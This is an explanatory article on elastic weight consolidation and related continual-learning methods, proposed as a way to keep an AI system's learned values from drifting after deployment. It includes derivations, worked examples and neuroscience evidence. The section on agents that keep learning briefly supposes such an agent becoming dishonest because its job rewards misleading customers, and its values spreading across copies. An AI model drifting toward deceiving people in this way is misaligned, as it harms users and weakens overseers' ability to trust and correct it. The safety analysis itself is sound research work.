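# Elastic weight consolidation and related methods for protecting the parameters that carry a learner's values

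## Learned values and the problem of forgetting

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a method for training an artificial neural network on something new while limiting the damage to what it learned earlier. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), and related methods followed, including synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses. These methods score each of the network's parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) by how much the earlier learning depends on it, then make the high-scoring parameters harder to change. Kirkpatrick and colleagues wanted to preserve skills, such as reading handwritten digits and playing video games, but the same methods might also protect an AI system's values, which are roughly what it pursues, prefers and refuses. A system that goes on learning after people have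 put it to use could lose or change its values as it gains knowledge. One proposal for preventing this is to find the parameters that carry the values and slow their change.

### How a network learns and forgets

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, and its behaviour depends on numbers that researchers call parameters, or weights. A large network has billions of them. Training starts from a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some body of examples. For each parameter, calculus gives the slope of the loss, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a small step down its own slope:

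θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · ∂L/∂θᵢ

Here θᵢ is the i-th parameter, L is the loss and η is a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats the step many thousands of times. Nothing in the rule refers to earlier training, so if L covers only the new examples, a parameter that was important for the old examples changes as freely as any other.

Training a neural network on something new usually causes catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier ability. Research on it goes back to McCloskey and Cohen's work of 1989, and for a long time many researchers thought neural networks could not avoid it.

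A network with two parameters can show the effect. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the correct output for the input (1, 0) is 2, and training from zero gives w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0. In task B, the correct output for (1, 1) is 5. The network outputs 2, which is 3 too low. The loss has the same slope in both parameters, so gradient descent raises them equally until they add up to 5, at w₁ = 3.5 and w₂ = 1.5. This solves task B, but the output on task A has risen from 2 to 3.5. Setting w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3 would solve both tasks, but nothing in the loss for task B steers training toward that solution.

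Kirkpatrick and colleagues demonstrated forgetting on a larger scale by training a single network on a series of equally hard tasks. They made each task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a standard set of digit images in a fixed way, with a new shuffle for each task. Error on the first task rose steeply as soon as training moved to the second, and it kept rising with more training and further tasks. The results were starker on ten Atari video games. An agent trained with ordinary gradient descent stayed below 1 on a scale where 0 means random play and 10 means human level or better at all ten games, because it never got beyond playing one game and forgot the others.

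Training on all the tasks at once avoids forgetting, since the loss then covers every task. A system that meets its tasks one after another can do this only if it keeps old examples and mixes them into new training, which researchers call replay. Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the store of examples has to grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Another remedy is to add a penalty for moving any parameter away from its old value. In the two-parameter network, suppose that training on task B minimises the squared error plus the squared distance that the parameters have moved. Training ends at w₁ = 3, w₂ = 1, which gives outputs of 3 on task A and 4 on task B. The correct outputs are 2 and 5, so the network is wrong by 1 on both. The digit network behaved similarly under a uniform penalty: it forgot the first task far less, but it had too little spare capacity to learn the second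 one properly.

This is the stability–plasticity trade-off, the conflict between keeping what a network has learned and being able to learn more. McCaffary (2021), in *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, called the balance between the two a major unresolved research topic. EWC and related methods start from the observation that this balance can differ from one parameter to another. In the example, if w₁ is frozen and w₂ is left free, training on task B goes straight to w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3. It is easy to choose which parameter to freeze there because task A never uses w₂. In a large network, the choice has to rely on an importance score for each parameter, which estimates how much an earlier ability suffers if that parameter changes.

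### What "values" means in two kinds of system

Testing whether a network has kept its values is harder than testing whether it can still read digits, because one must first decide what should be preserved, and that depends on how the system is built.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, writes about "brain-like" artificial general intelligence, meaning future machines that would learn in roughly the way a brain does. *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online series that he revised in January 2026, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the striatum. Its outputs are random at first and become useful only through experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes fix its circuits. Among other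 jobs, it sends reward signals that train the rest of the brain, such as negative signals for pain and positive ones for eating when hungry. Concepts such as debt or popularity exist only in the learning subsystem, so a person's wish to get out of debt grows out of the interaction between innate rewards and learned concepts and is not itself an innate drive. *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety* traces even the wish for compassion or justice, directly or indirectly, to the same reward system.

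His chapter on *The technical alignment problem* applies the scheme to machines. A programmer writes the reward function, which takes the place of the innate drives. The agent learns a world model, which predicts what is true and what will happen, and a value function, which rates how good a situation, thought or plan is. The agent builds a plan from concepts in the world model, and the value function estimates the reward that would follow. If the rating is good, the agent keeps the plan and acts on it; if it is bad, the agent drops the plan and thinks of something else. Later rewards correct the estimates.

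An agent of this kind would have its values largely in the value function. Its reward circuits stay fixed, but two agents with identical circuits could end up wanting different things if their histories differed. The values also depend on the agent's concepts, because the value function rates plans by the concepts in them. If the agent's concept of a person shifts, the same rating applies to something different. Still, knowledge and values are separate enough in this design that one can imagine slowing learning in the value function while leaving the rest free to learn. Protecting values also raises a problem that does not arise in digit recognition. Byrnes stresses that a learned value function can easily fail to match the reward function, and that the reward function can easily fail to match the designer's intentions. A value function that resists change also resists correction, so it is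 worth protecting only once the values are good. This account is Byrnes's own reading of the neuroscience, and he says that nobody has yet invented the brain's learning method in software.

Developers don't set aside any part of today's language models for values. They train a model on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it further on how to behave, and the same parameters carry its grammar, factual knowledge and behavior. Researchers can measure only what the model does, and they mostly measure whether it refuses harmful requests. They send it a fixed list of such requests and calculate the share it complies with, called the attack success rate (ASR), where lower is safer.

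Refusal is a popular measure largely because it is easy to count, but it covers only a small part of having values. A model that declines to explain how to make a weapon may still flatter or mislead its users, and a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score. Developers commonly want their models to be helpful and honest as well as harmless, and refusal rates mainly measure harmlessness. So when researchers report that a method preserved a language model's "safety" or "alignment" through further training, the claim is often about refusal alone.

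The designer of Byrnes's agent knows roughly where its value-relevant parameters are, meaning the parameters whose change would alter what the system pursues, prefers or refuses. In a language model, these parameters could be anywhere, and most of them probably serve other functions too.

### An agent that never stops learning

A developer can test a model with frozen parameters before releasing it, and users get those same parameters. The model can still take in new facts during a conversation, but its parameters don't change. If the parameters keep changing in use, as they do in an animal, the tests before release describe only a starting point, and changes too small to notice in any one week can add up.

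The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways in which a language-model agent's values might change after release. One is that the developer loses control over the training data. Before release, a company can remove examples that teach bad habits, but an agent that learns on the job learns from whatever the job rewards. The essay compares this to people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or better at manipulation when they work in sales.

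The agent may also revise its own goals by thinking about them. In one version of this, which the researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization, an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as some people move from common-sense morality to utilitarianism. Conflicts between goals could trigger this, and an agent with lasting memory would keep its conclusions. Finally, changes in values can spread from one copy of a model to another through shared memories or parameter updates.

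Only some of this is forgetting in the sense of the digit experiments, where the old ability disappears as a side effect because the new loss does not measure it. If an agent earns more by misleading customers, its loss pushes directly against its honesty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent accidental damage may be too weak to resist that steady pressure. Values can also change without any change in the parameters, if the agent stores what it learns as text and reads it back later. The essay calls it somewhat unlikely that companies will publicly offer agents whose learning is both unbounded and unreadable, but it predicts that open-source versions will appear.

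Where learning does change the parameters, the proposal is to store the system's parameters as an anchor at a time when its values are acceptable, and to estimate how important each parameter is to those values. As learning continues, a penalty discourages the important parameters from moving away from the anchor, while the rest can move with little penalty. In EWC, the penalty works like a spring that is stiffer for more important parameters. If this works, the agent keeps acquiring facts and skills at nearly full speed while what it cares about changes slowly.

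How slowly the parameters that carry an agent's values should change is a matter of judgement. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that some refinement of an agent's goals will often be desirable and even necessary, which is a reason not to freeze those parameters outright. It can also be hard to decide when to compute the importance scores. Training in the digit experiments had known boundaries between tasks, which gave a natural time to compute them, but continuous experience may have no such boundaries.

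### The evidence from dendritic spines

The idea of protecting connections one at a time came from neuroscience. DeepMind's *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of EWC, distinguishes two processes by which brains retain memories. In systems consolidation, the quick-learning parts of the brain imprint memories on the slow-learning parts, partly through recall, which can happen in dreams. In synaptic consolidation, connections that were important for earlier learning become harder to overwrite. Replay resembles systems consolidation, while EWC is modeled on synaptic consolidation. Theorists have also described synapses that store changes on several timescales.

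Most excitatory connections in the brain sit on dendritic spines, tiny outgrowths on the branches of the receiving neuron. A spine's structure often changes when the strength of its connection changes, so neuroscientists can observe physical traces of learning. Yang and colleagues (2009) did this in mice that learned new skills. According to the 2018 review *The Role of Actin Cytoskeleton in Dendritic Spines*, some of the spines that formed during learning lasted for weeks, and the number of stable spines correlated with how well the mice performed.

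Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who drew on the study for EWC, make a stronger claim. They say that spines grow as a mouse learns, that the enlarged spines survive the learning of other tasks, and that this explains why the mouse still has the skill months later. A correlation alone doesn't establish this, since good learners might grow more lasting spines for some other reason.

Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2015) manipulated spines directly. They gave mice an engineered form of Rac1, a protein that can make spines shrink. They designed it to gather in recently strengthened spines and become active only under blue light. The mice learned to run on a rotating rod. When the researchers switched on the light, the spines shrank, and the mice lost the skill and soon fell off, as *Miniaturized Technologies for Enhancement of Motor Plasticity* describes. The treatment did not impair their performance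 on a different task they had learned earlier, according to the 2020 review *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution*. This selective loss is the most important result for EWC because it ties one skill to one set of connections.

The sets were not entirely separate, however. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* reports that when mice trained on the rod then learned to cross a beam, more than half of the spines strengthened by the beam task were ones that rod training had not strengthened, so the overlap could still have been considerable. Repeating the same task strengthened the same spines again.

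Another limitation is that the researchers shrank the spines a day after training, according to *The Role of Actin Cytoskeleton in Dendritic Spines*. The experiment is therefore evidence about young memories, and provides little evidence about what maintains a skill for months.

Poor recall after Rac1 activation can be temporary. In the 2019 study *Interplay between α2-chimaerin and Rac1 activity determines dynamic maintenance of long-term memory*, researchers used light to activate Rac1 in mouse hippocampal neurons that had been active during training. Memory dropped immediately, on day 4, and had recovered wholly or partly by day 7. This does not contradict the work on the rotating rod, because the experiment involved another brain region and targeted whole cells. In 2026, *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* still treated the storage of memories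 in spines as a hypothesis and the causes of a spine's long life as only partly understood.

Neither Yang's group nor Hayashi-Takagi's studied values. Staying on a rotating rod is a skill, and a mouse that has forgotten it may want just as much not to fall. Work on conditioned place preference, in which an animal comes to favour a place it associates with a reward, is closer to a study of values. *The Role of Actin Cytoskeleton in Dendritic Spines* reports that interfering with actin, the protein scaffold that gives spines their shape, in part of the amygdala impaired such a preference after animals had formed it. The experiment did not test whether protecting the spines would have kept the preference safe from new learning.

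## Elastic weight consolidation, step by step

Once a network has learned task A and EWC has stored the anchor and the importance scores, training on task B minimises this loss:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

θ stands for all the parameters, θᵢ for the i-th parameter and θ*ᵢ for its anchor. L_B is the ordinary loss on task B. Fᵢ is the importance score. EWC uses the parameter's Fisher information on task A, which measures how sharply the network's output probabilities change when that parameter changes. The sum runs over every parameter. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty pulls each parameter back toward its anchor with a force of λFᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ).

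Computing the scores takes one pass over task A's data, which can then be discarded. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected a good solution for task B to lie close to the anchor because a large network usually has many parameter settings that perform equally well.

### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The formula comes from treating the parameters as unknown quantities and the training data as evidence about them. A probability distribution called the prior describes what one believes about the parameters before seeing the data, and the posterior describes what one believes afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. In logarithms, for task A's data:

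log p(θ | A) = log p(A | θ) + log p(θ) − log p(A)

The term log p(A | θ) is the loss on task A with its sign reversed, since the usual losses are negative log-probabilities. The last term does not depend on θ, so it does not affect which parameters are best.

Now task B arrives. If its data are independent of task A's, the same rule gives

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

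The posterior after task A has become the prior for task B, and the derivation so far is exact. The only data term on the right-hand side is task B's loss, because log p(θ | A) already contains everything task A's data implied about the parameters. A learner that could store this function exactly would reach the same answer as one trained on both tasks together.

No one can store it, because it is a function of millions of variables with no compact form. EWC uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces a complicated distribution with a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on its peak. Aich (2021), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, works through the steps. One expands log p(θ | A) as a Taylor series around θ*, the solution to task A. The slope at a peak is zero, so the first-order term disappears. Dropping everything beyond the second order leaves

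log p(θ | A) ≈ constant − ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the loss curves upward in each direction away from θ*. The logarithm of a Gaussian has the same quadratic form, with H as its precision, the inverse of its variance. Where the curvature is high, the Gaussian is narrow, so task A's data constrain the parameter tightly and a small change to it raises task A's loss a lot.

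A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. EWC replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose for three properties: near a minimum it equals the second derivative of the loss, it can be computed from first derivatives alone, and it never gives negative curvature. EWC then keeps only the diagonal of that matrix, one number Fᵢ per parameter, ignoring interactions between parameters. The quadratic term becomes ½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)², and adding L_B gives the EWC loss with λ = 1.

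The derivation therefore leaves no freedom to choose λ. If the loss and the Fisher information are both averages over examples, Bayes' rule sets λ to the ratio of the two data sets' sizes, which is 1 when they are equal. In practice researchers find λ by trial and error, and it often ends up far from 1, so Bayes' rule is a good argument for the form of the penalty but gives little guidance on its strength. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 for the Atari games. Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, searched a wide range of values on three image data sets and settled on between 100 and 10,000 for EWC. They also object that the Bayesian account assumes the slope of the loss on the old task is exactly zero, which is unlikely in practice.

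### A worked example

Suppose a network has two parameters, with an anchor at (1, 1) and Fisher scores of 10 and 0.1. Assume these scores exactly match the curvature of the loss on task A, so that moving away from the anchor raises it by ½[10(θ₁ − 1)² + 0.1(θ₂ − 1)²]. The loss on task B is ½[(θ₁ − 3)² + (θ₂ − 3)²], so training on task B alone would move both parameters to 3.

With λ = 1, the minimum lies where the slopes of the two losses cancel:

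(θ₁ − 3) + 10(θ₁ − 1) = 0, so θ₁ = 13/11 ≈ 1.18

(θ₂ − 3) + 0.1(θ₂ − 1) = 0, so θ₂ = 3.1/1.1 ≈ 2.82

The important parameter barely moves, while the unimportant one moves nearly all the way to its best value for task B. For comparison, a uniform penalty can use the average of the two scores, 5.05, for both parameters.

| Penalty | Final (θ₁, θ₂) | Rise in task A's loss | Loss on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
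| None | (3, 3) | 20.2 | 0 |
| Uniform, 5.05 | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.55 | 2.79 |
| EWC | (1.18, 2.82) | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Parameters frozen | (1, 1) | 0 | 4 |

EWC beats the uniform penalty on both tasks but still leaves much of task B unlearned. Almost all of the remaining loss of 1.67 comes from θ₁, which has a different best value for each task. No penalty can satisfy both, and changing λ only shifts the compromise. At λ = 0.1, the loss on task A rises by 5.2 and the loss on task B falls to 0.5. At λ = 10, the loss on task A rises by only 0.05, but the loss on task B is 2.46. EWC works well when the new task can be learned by changing parameters that the old one hardly uses.

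### What the diagonal leaves out

The example was kind to EWC because each parameter affected task A separately. In most networks they act together. Consider a network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ that has learned a task whose only input is (1, 1). Its output is w₁ + w₂, so the task depends only on the sum. If the loss is half the squared error, the full Fisher matrix is

[[1, 1], [1, 1]]

and the diagonal scores are 1 and 1. Raising both weights by 1 raises the output by 2 and the loss by 2, but the EWC penalty (with λ = 1) is only 1. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output as it was and costs nothing, yet the penalty is again 1. The diagonal is too lenient about changes that add up and too strict about changes that cancel.

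The penalty understates the increase in loss by more as the number of weights grows. With 100 weights and an input of 100 ones, raising every weight by 0.1 changes the output by 10 and increases the loss by 50, while the penalty is 0.5. A value that depends on many parameters could therefore change a great deal if they all moved slightly in the same direction, and the penalty would stay small.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their importance scores by adding random noise to the weights of an agent that had learned the Atari game Breakout. Noise that went mainly to low-scoring weights hurt the agent's play less than noise spread evenly, which supports the scores as a rough guide. They then restricted the noise to changes that, according to the Fisher information, should not affect the output at all, but these changes did as much harm as the noise that went mainly to low-scoring weights.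 The team concluded that EWC is too confident that certain parameters are unimportant, and that this is probably its chief limitation.

Kronecker-factored methods keep some of the off-diagonal information with modest extra storage. In a single layer, the slope for each weight is the product of a signal coming into the layer, a, and a signal passed back from the output, g. These methods store two small tables, the average of aaᵀ and the average of ggᵀ, and approximate the layer's Fisher matrix by their Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one table by every entry of the other. For a layer that connects 400 units to 400 units, the full Fisher matrix has 25.6 billion entries, its diagonal has 160,000 (one per weight), and the two tables together have 320,000.

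James Martens and Roger Grosse built an optimisation method on this structure in 2015, and Hippolyt Ritter, Aleksandar Botev and David Barber applied it to forgetting in 2018. For the network with the single input (1, 1), the factored form is exact. In larger networks it treats a and g as unrelated and ignores interactions between layers, so it corrects only part of the diagonal approximation's error.

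### Computing the Fisher information

The Fisher score of a parameter for a network that assigns probabilities to labels is

Fᵢ = average over inputs x of Σ_y p(y | x) · (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

For each old input and each label y the network could give, we compute how fast the label's log-probability changes with θᵢ and square the result. We average these squares over the labels, weighted by the probability the network itself gives each label, and then average over the old inputs to get the score.

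This formula does not use the correct labels in the training data, but a common shortcut called the empirical Fisher does. It skips the sum and squares the slope for the correct label alone. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, found it considerably less useful than the Fisher information as a measure of curvature. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argued that it does not estimate the Fisher information at all, because the labels come from the data and not from the model.

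The difference is clear in a network that has fitted its data perfectly, such as the one that forgot task A in the example with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1). Its true Fisher scores after task A are 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, so EWC leaves w₁ unchanged and solves both tasks. The empirical Fisher multiplies each score by the squared error on the training example. That error is zero after task A, so both scores and the penalty are zero, and the network forgets task A as it would without EWC. Kunstner and colleagues show that, in general, the empirical Fisher goes to zero as the errors shrink, while the true Fisher approaches the Hessian.

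The true and empirical scores can agree when a well-trained model's probabilities resemble those in the data, which is the usual defence of the shortcut. Suppose a model gives label 1 a probability of 0.99, computed from one parameter through the standard logistic curve. The true Fisher score is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The empirical score is 0.0001 for an example with label 1 and 0.98 for one with label 0. If one example in a hundred has label 0, the empirical scores average 0.0099, which matches the true score. If the training set contains only label 1, the average is 0.0001, about a hundredth of the true score. Kunstner and colleagues conclude that agreement requires a model able to represent the true probabilities and enough data relative to the model's size. Large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, which violates the second condition.

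A confident model's low scores are a concern when the goal is to protect values. If a model has learned to refuse a request with near certainty, the parameters behind that refusal can get small scores under either formula, and far smaller ones under the empirical version.

EWC's original paper did not specify how to compute the scores. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, say they later learned that it had used the true Fisher. By then, others had already implemented EWC with the empirical Fisher. The confusion continues in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), which defines the Fisher information matrix with labels drawn from the data, as the empirical Fisher does.

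Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of computing the scores on small image tasks, each requiring the network to tell two classes apart. He ran every experiment 30 times. One method averages or adds up the slopes of a whole batch of examples before squaring. It is popular because standard software returns slopes in that form, and van de Ven thinks it is probably the most widely used. It is also the crudest, because slopes with opposite signs cancel. Two examples with slopes of +1 and −1 should give an average square of 1, but their batch gives 0. The results below are for five tasks made from the CIFAR-10 set of photographs, using the best λ for each method.

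| How the scores were computed | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all old examples | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 old examples | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One label per example, drawn from the model | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Correct label only (empirical Fisher) | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Correct label only, in batches of 128 | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No EWC | 69.5% | 627 s |

The advantage of exact computation is at most about 1.6 percentage points, with standard errors of roughly 0.7 on each figure, so the evidence for it is moderate, though Van de Ven calls the advantage substantial. All five versions beat training without EWC by about 14 points or more. On a simpler set of handwritten digits, all five reached about 99%.

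The choice had a much larger effect on λ. On the digits, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. Someone who copies λ from a paper that computed the scores differently may therefore apply a penalty far too weak or too strong, and a comparison that finds EWC ineffective may have tested a badly scaled penalty. Van de Ven advises computing the scores exactly and, if that takes too long, using fewer examples. His table supports this, since 500 examples took about as long as the batched shortcut. Kunstner and colleagues add that drawing one label from the model takes no more computation than using the correct one, which removes the main practical argument for the empirical Fisher.

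### More than two tasks

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the network close to the solutions of both earlier tasks, using either a separate penalty for each or one combined penalty. Huszár (2017) pointed out in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* that separate penalties give the earliest tasks too much weight. The network learned task B under a penalty that kept it near its solution for task A, so a penalty centered on the task B solution already accounts for task A. Adding another penalty centered on the task A solution counts that task twice.

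A one-parameter example shows the error. Let the losses on tasks A, B and C be ½θ², ½(θ − 2)² and ½(θ − 4)², and take λ = 1. All three have a curvature of 1, so every Fisher score is 1. After task A the parameter is at 0, and training on task B with EWC moves it to 1. Huszár's version then uses a single penalty centred on 1, weighted by the sum of the two scores, which is 2. Training on task C minimises ½(θ − 4)² + (θ − 1)² and ends at θ = 2, the same value as training on all three tasks at once. With separate penalties centred on 0 and 1, training ends at 1.67, too close to the first task's solution.

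Huszár's version also saves memory, because it needs only one anchor and one running total of scores, however many tasks there have been. It is the basis of online EWC, the form van de Ven used in his comparison. Many researchers still write EWC with one penalty per earlier task, as in *Three types of incremental learning* (2022) and *SLE-FNO* (2026). Huszár notes that raising λ for later tasks can partly offset the bias.

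If the first task was learning good values, extra weight on it might be welcome. A researcher who wants the extra weight would do better to give task A's scores a larger λ on purpose, since the accidental bias depends on how many tasks follow and what they are.

### How large λ makes training diverge

A stronger penalty should mean better protection, but gradient descent limits how strong it can be. In the worked example with Fisher scores of 10 and 0.1, let the step size η be 0.1. Each step multiplies the distance between θ₁ and its final position by

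1 − η(1 + λF₁) = 0.9 − λ

At λ = 1 the factor is −0.1, so θ₁ overshoots slightly and settles almost at once. At λ = 1.5 it is −0.6, and θ₁ swings back and forth before settling. At λ = 1.9 the factor is −1 and the swings never shrink. Above that they grow. At λ = 2 each swing is 10% larger than the last, and after 100 steps θ₁ is more than 1,000 units from where it should be. Training with this step size therefore cannot reach the compromise calculated for λ = 10 in the worked example. θ₂ still converges, so a single parameter with a high score is enough to make the run fail.

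Lubana and colleagues analysed this for the whole family of methods that use a squared penalty. They rewrote the update for each parameter as

θᵢ ← (1 − ηλFᵢ) θᵢ + ηλFᵢ θ*ᵢ − η ∂L_B/∂θᵢ

The first two terms are a weighted average of the parameter's current value and its anchor, as long as ηλFᵢ is between 0 and 1. Above 1, the pull carries the parameter past its anchor. Lubana and colleagues recommend keeping the product below 1 for every parameter. In the example, this means keeping λ below 1, which leaves a margin below the exact limit of 1.9.

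The same equation shows how the penalty slows learning. At the first step every parameter is at its anchor, so the penalty's gradient is zero and important parameters move as fast as the rest. The penalty then gradually undoes each update from task B, leaving only a fraction (1 − ηλFᵢ)ᵏ of it after k steps. In the example with λ = 0.5, an update to θ₁ has shrunk by 99.9% after ten steps, while one to θ₂ has shrunk by about 5%. An important parameter can still end up far from its anchor if task B keeps moving it in the same direction.

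To check the stability condition, Lubana and colleagues trained a six-layer network with 1.2 million parameters on ten tasks made from photographs. EWC training was stable when no parameter broke the condition and unstable when five did. On two other image datasets, it was unstable when 35 parameters and one parameter broke the condition, respectively. Capping those parameters' scores so that ηλFᵢ was exactly 1 made training stable again, with good accuracy, which is strong evidence that those few parameters had caused the failure. But a capped parameter is effectively frozen, so if λ is very large, the cap freezes much of the network.

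The highest score in the network therefore limits how large λ can be for every parameter. This matters when the scores differ widely in size. In the networks that Lubana and colleagues studied, EWC gave much lower scores to the layers nearer the output, and earlier research had found that forgetting comes mainly from changes in those layers. A λ small enough to keep the highest-scoring parameters stable can then leave those layers almost free to move. Someone who wants to protect a model's values can't raise λ until they stop changing without also reducing the step size, which slows all learning.

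Lubana and colleagues proposed a two-step update. The network takes an ordinary step on the new task, and then each parameter moves a fraction of the way back to its anchor. The fraction depends on how important the parameter is to the old tasks relative to the new one. It always lies between 0 and 1, so the parameter cannot overshoot its anchor. This removes λ. Across their experiments, the method raised average accuracy by 6.2% and reduced forgetting compared with the standard penalties, though replay still gave higher accuracy.

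## Synaptic intelligence, memory aware synapses and what importance scores measure

EWC scores each parameter once, after training on the old task has finished, using a separate pass over that task's data. In *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) proposed computing the scores during training instead. They also objected that computing the Fisher information exactly requires summing over every possible output label, which is slow when there are many. Their method, synaptic intelligence (SI), scores a parameter by how much its own movement lowered the loss.

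### Synaptic intelligence

In one small training step the loss changes by roughly the sum, over all parameters, of slope times movement. Each parameter therefore makes its own contribution to the change, and SI adds up these contributions over the whole of training:

ωᵢ = − Σₜ gᵢ(t) · δᵢ(t)

Here gᵢ(t) is the slope of the loss for parameter i at step t, and δᵢ(t) is how far the parameter moved in that step. The minus sign makes a fall in the loss count as positive. If the steps are tiny and the slopes exact, the ωᵢ of all the parameters add up to the total drop in the loss. At the end of the task SI divides each sum by the squared distance the parameter travelled:

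Ωᵢ = ωᵢ / (Δᵢ² + ξ)

Δᵢ is the difference between the parameter's first and last values, and ξ is a small constant that keeps the score finite when a parameter has hardly moved. The running sums then go back to zero for the next task, and the Ωᵢ of successive tasks accumulate. Training on task B minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + c Σᵢ Ωᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where c sets the strength and θ*ᵢ is the anchor, as in EWC.

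A single weight shows why the division is there. Let the loss on the old task be ½h(θ − θ*)², where h is the curvature, and let training start at a distance d from θ*. The loss falls from ½hd² to zero, so ω = ½hd². The weight has travelled a distance d, so with ξ = 0 the score is Ω = h/2. With c = 1 the penalty is (h/2)(θ − θ*)², which is the old loss exactly. The starting distance has cancelled out. EWC arrives at the same penalty from the other side, with a Fisher score of h and a factor of ½ in front. (The general formula of Zenke and colleagues also gives h/2, although the special case they write out for weights that don't interact omits the ½.)

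When weights act together, SI makes a different error from EWC. Suppose again that a network adds up 100 weights, each multiplied by an input of 1, and that training raised them all equally from zero. Each weight is then credited with a hundredth of the drop in the loss, and its score is 50. Raising every weight by a further 0.1 adds 50 to the old loss, and SI's penalty is also 50, where EWC's was 0.5. But raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering another by 0.1 leaves the old loss unchanged, and SI's penalty is 1, against 0.01 under EWC. In this network, SI's penalty is accurate for movement in the direction training moved the weights, but for changes that cancel it is a hundred times larger than EWC's.

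Zenke and colleagues claim an exact match only for two tasks. When the loss is not quadratic, its curvature varies along the path, and they expect no simple relation between SI's score and the curvature at the end point.

### Noise and pretrained networks

Training usually estimates slopes at each step from a minibatch, a small random sample of the data. SI uses the same estimate twice, once to move the parameter and once to calculate how much the move helped. Suppose the true slope is 1 and the minibatch adds an error of +3 or −3 with equal chance, so the estimate is 4 or −2. With a step size of η, the real reduction in loss averages η per step. SI records η times the squared estimate, which is 16η or 4η and averages 10η. For a weight with the same noise but a true slope of zero, SI would record 9η per step even though the moves don't lower the loss.

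Zenke and colleagues knew that noise inflates the scores, so they advised setting c below 1 and used 0.1 for the shuffled-digit tasks. A smaller c corrects the overall size of the penalty but not the ranking of the weights, because some weights have noisier slopes than others.

SI errs in the opposite direction, underestimating importance, when it starts from a pretrained network. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Memory Aware Synapses* that a new task may rely heavily on weights that were already well placed and so hardly move. Suppose two weights both have a curvature of 1, and ξ is 0.1, the value used for the shuffled digits. A weight that starts at a distance of 1 from its final value gets a score of 0.45, close to the ideal 0.5, while one that starts at a distance of 0.1 gets 0.045. The two matter equally to the task, but the penalty holds the second only a tenth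 as firmly. A weight that starts exactly at its final value gets no protection.

### Memory aware synapses

The alternative that Aljundi and colleagues proposed, memory aware synapses (MAS), ignores the loss. It asks how strongly the network's output reacts to each parameter:

Ωᵢ = (1/N) Σₓ | ∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂θᵢ |

f(x) is the list of outputs for an input x, ‖f(x)‖² is the sum of their squares, and N is the number of inputs. The vertical bars remove the sign, so slopes from different inputs can't cancel. The penalty has the same form as SI's. Computing a separate slope for each output would need one backward calculation per output, while the sum of squares needs only one. On two pairs of image tasks the cheap version and the full one lost 0.50% and 0.51% of accuracy on the first task, so the shortcut cost nothing measurable.

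The MAS formula does not use the correct answers. In the two-weight network that learned to output 2 for the input (1, 0), the weights end at (2, 0) and the squared output is 4. The slope of the squared output is 4 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, so MAS correctly protects w₁. The empirical Fisher gave both weights a score of zero because the loss gradient is zero at the minimum, but a network's output usually still changes with its weights at that point.

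The sum of squares also has a weakness, since the score grows with the size of the output. If the correct output had been 20, w₁ would have scored 40, and if it had been 0, w₁ would have scored 0, even though the same change to w₁ would do equal damage in both cases.

The importance scores also depend on whether the formula uses the network's probabilities or its logits, the raw outputs that the network converts into probabilities. In *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, Benzing (2020) read the MAS paper as suggesting probabilities but found that its published code appears to use logits. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the scores computed from logits without changing any prediction. The two versions performed equally well in his tests.

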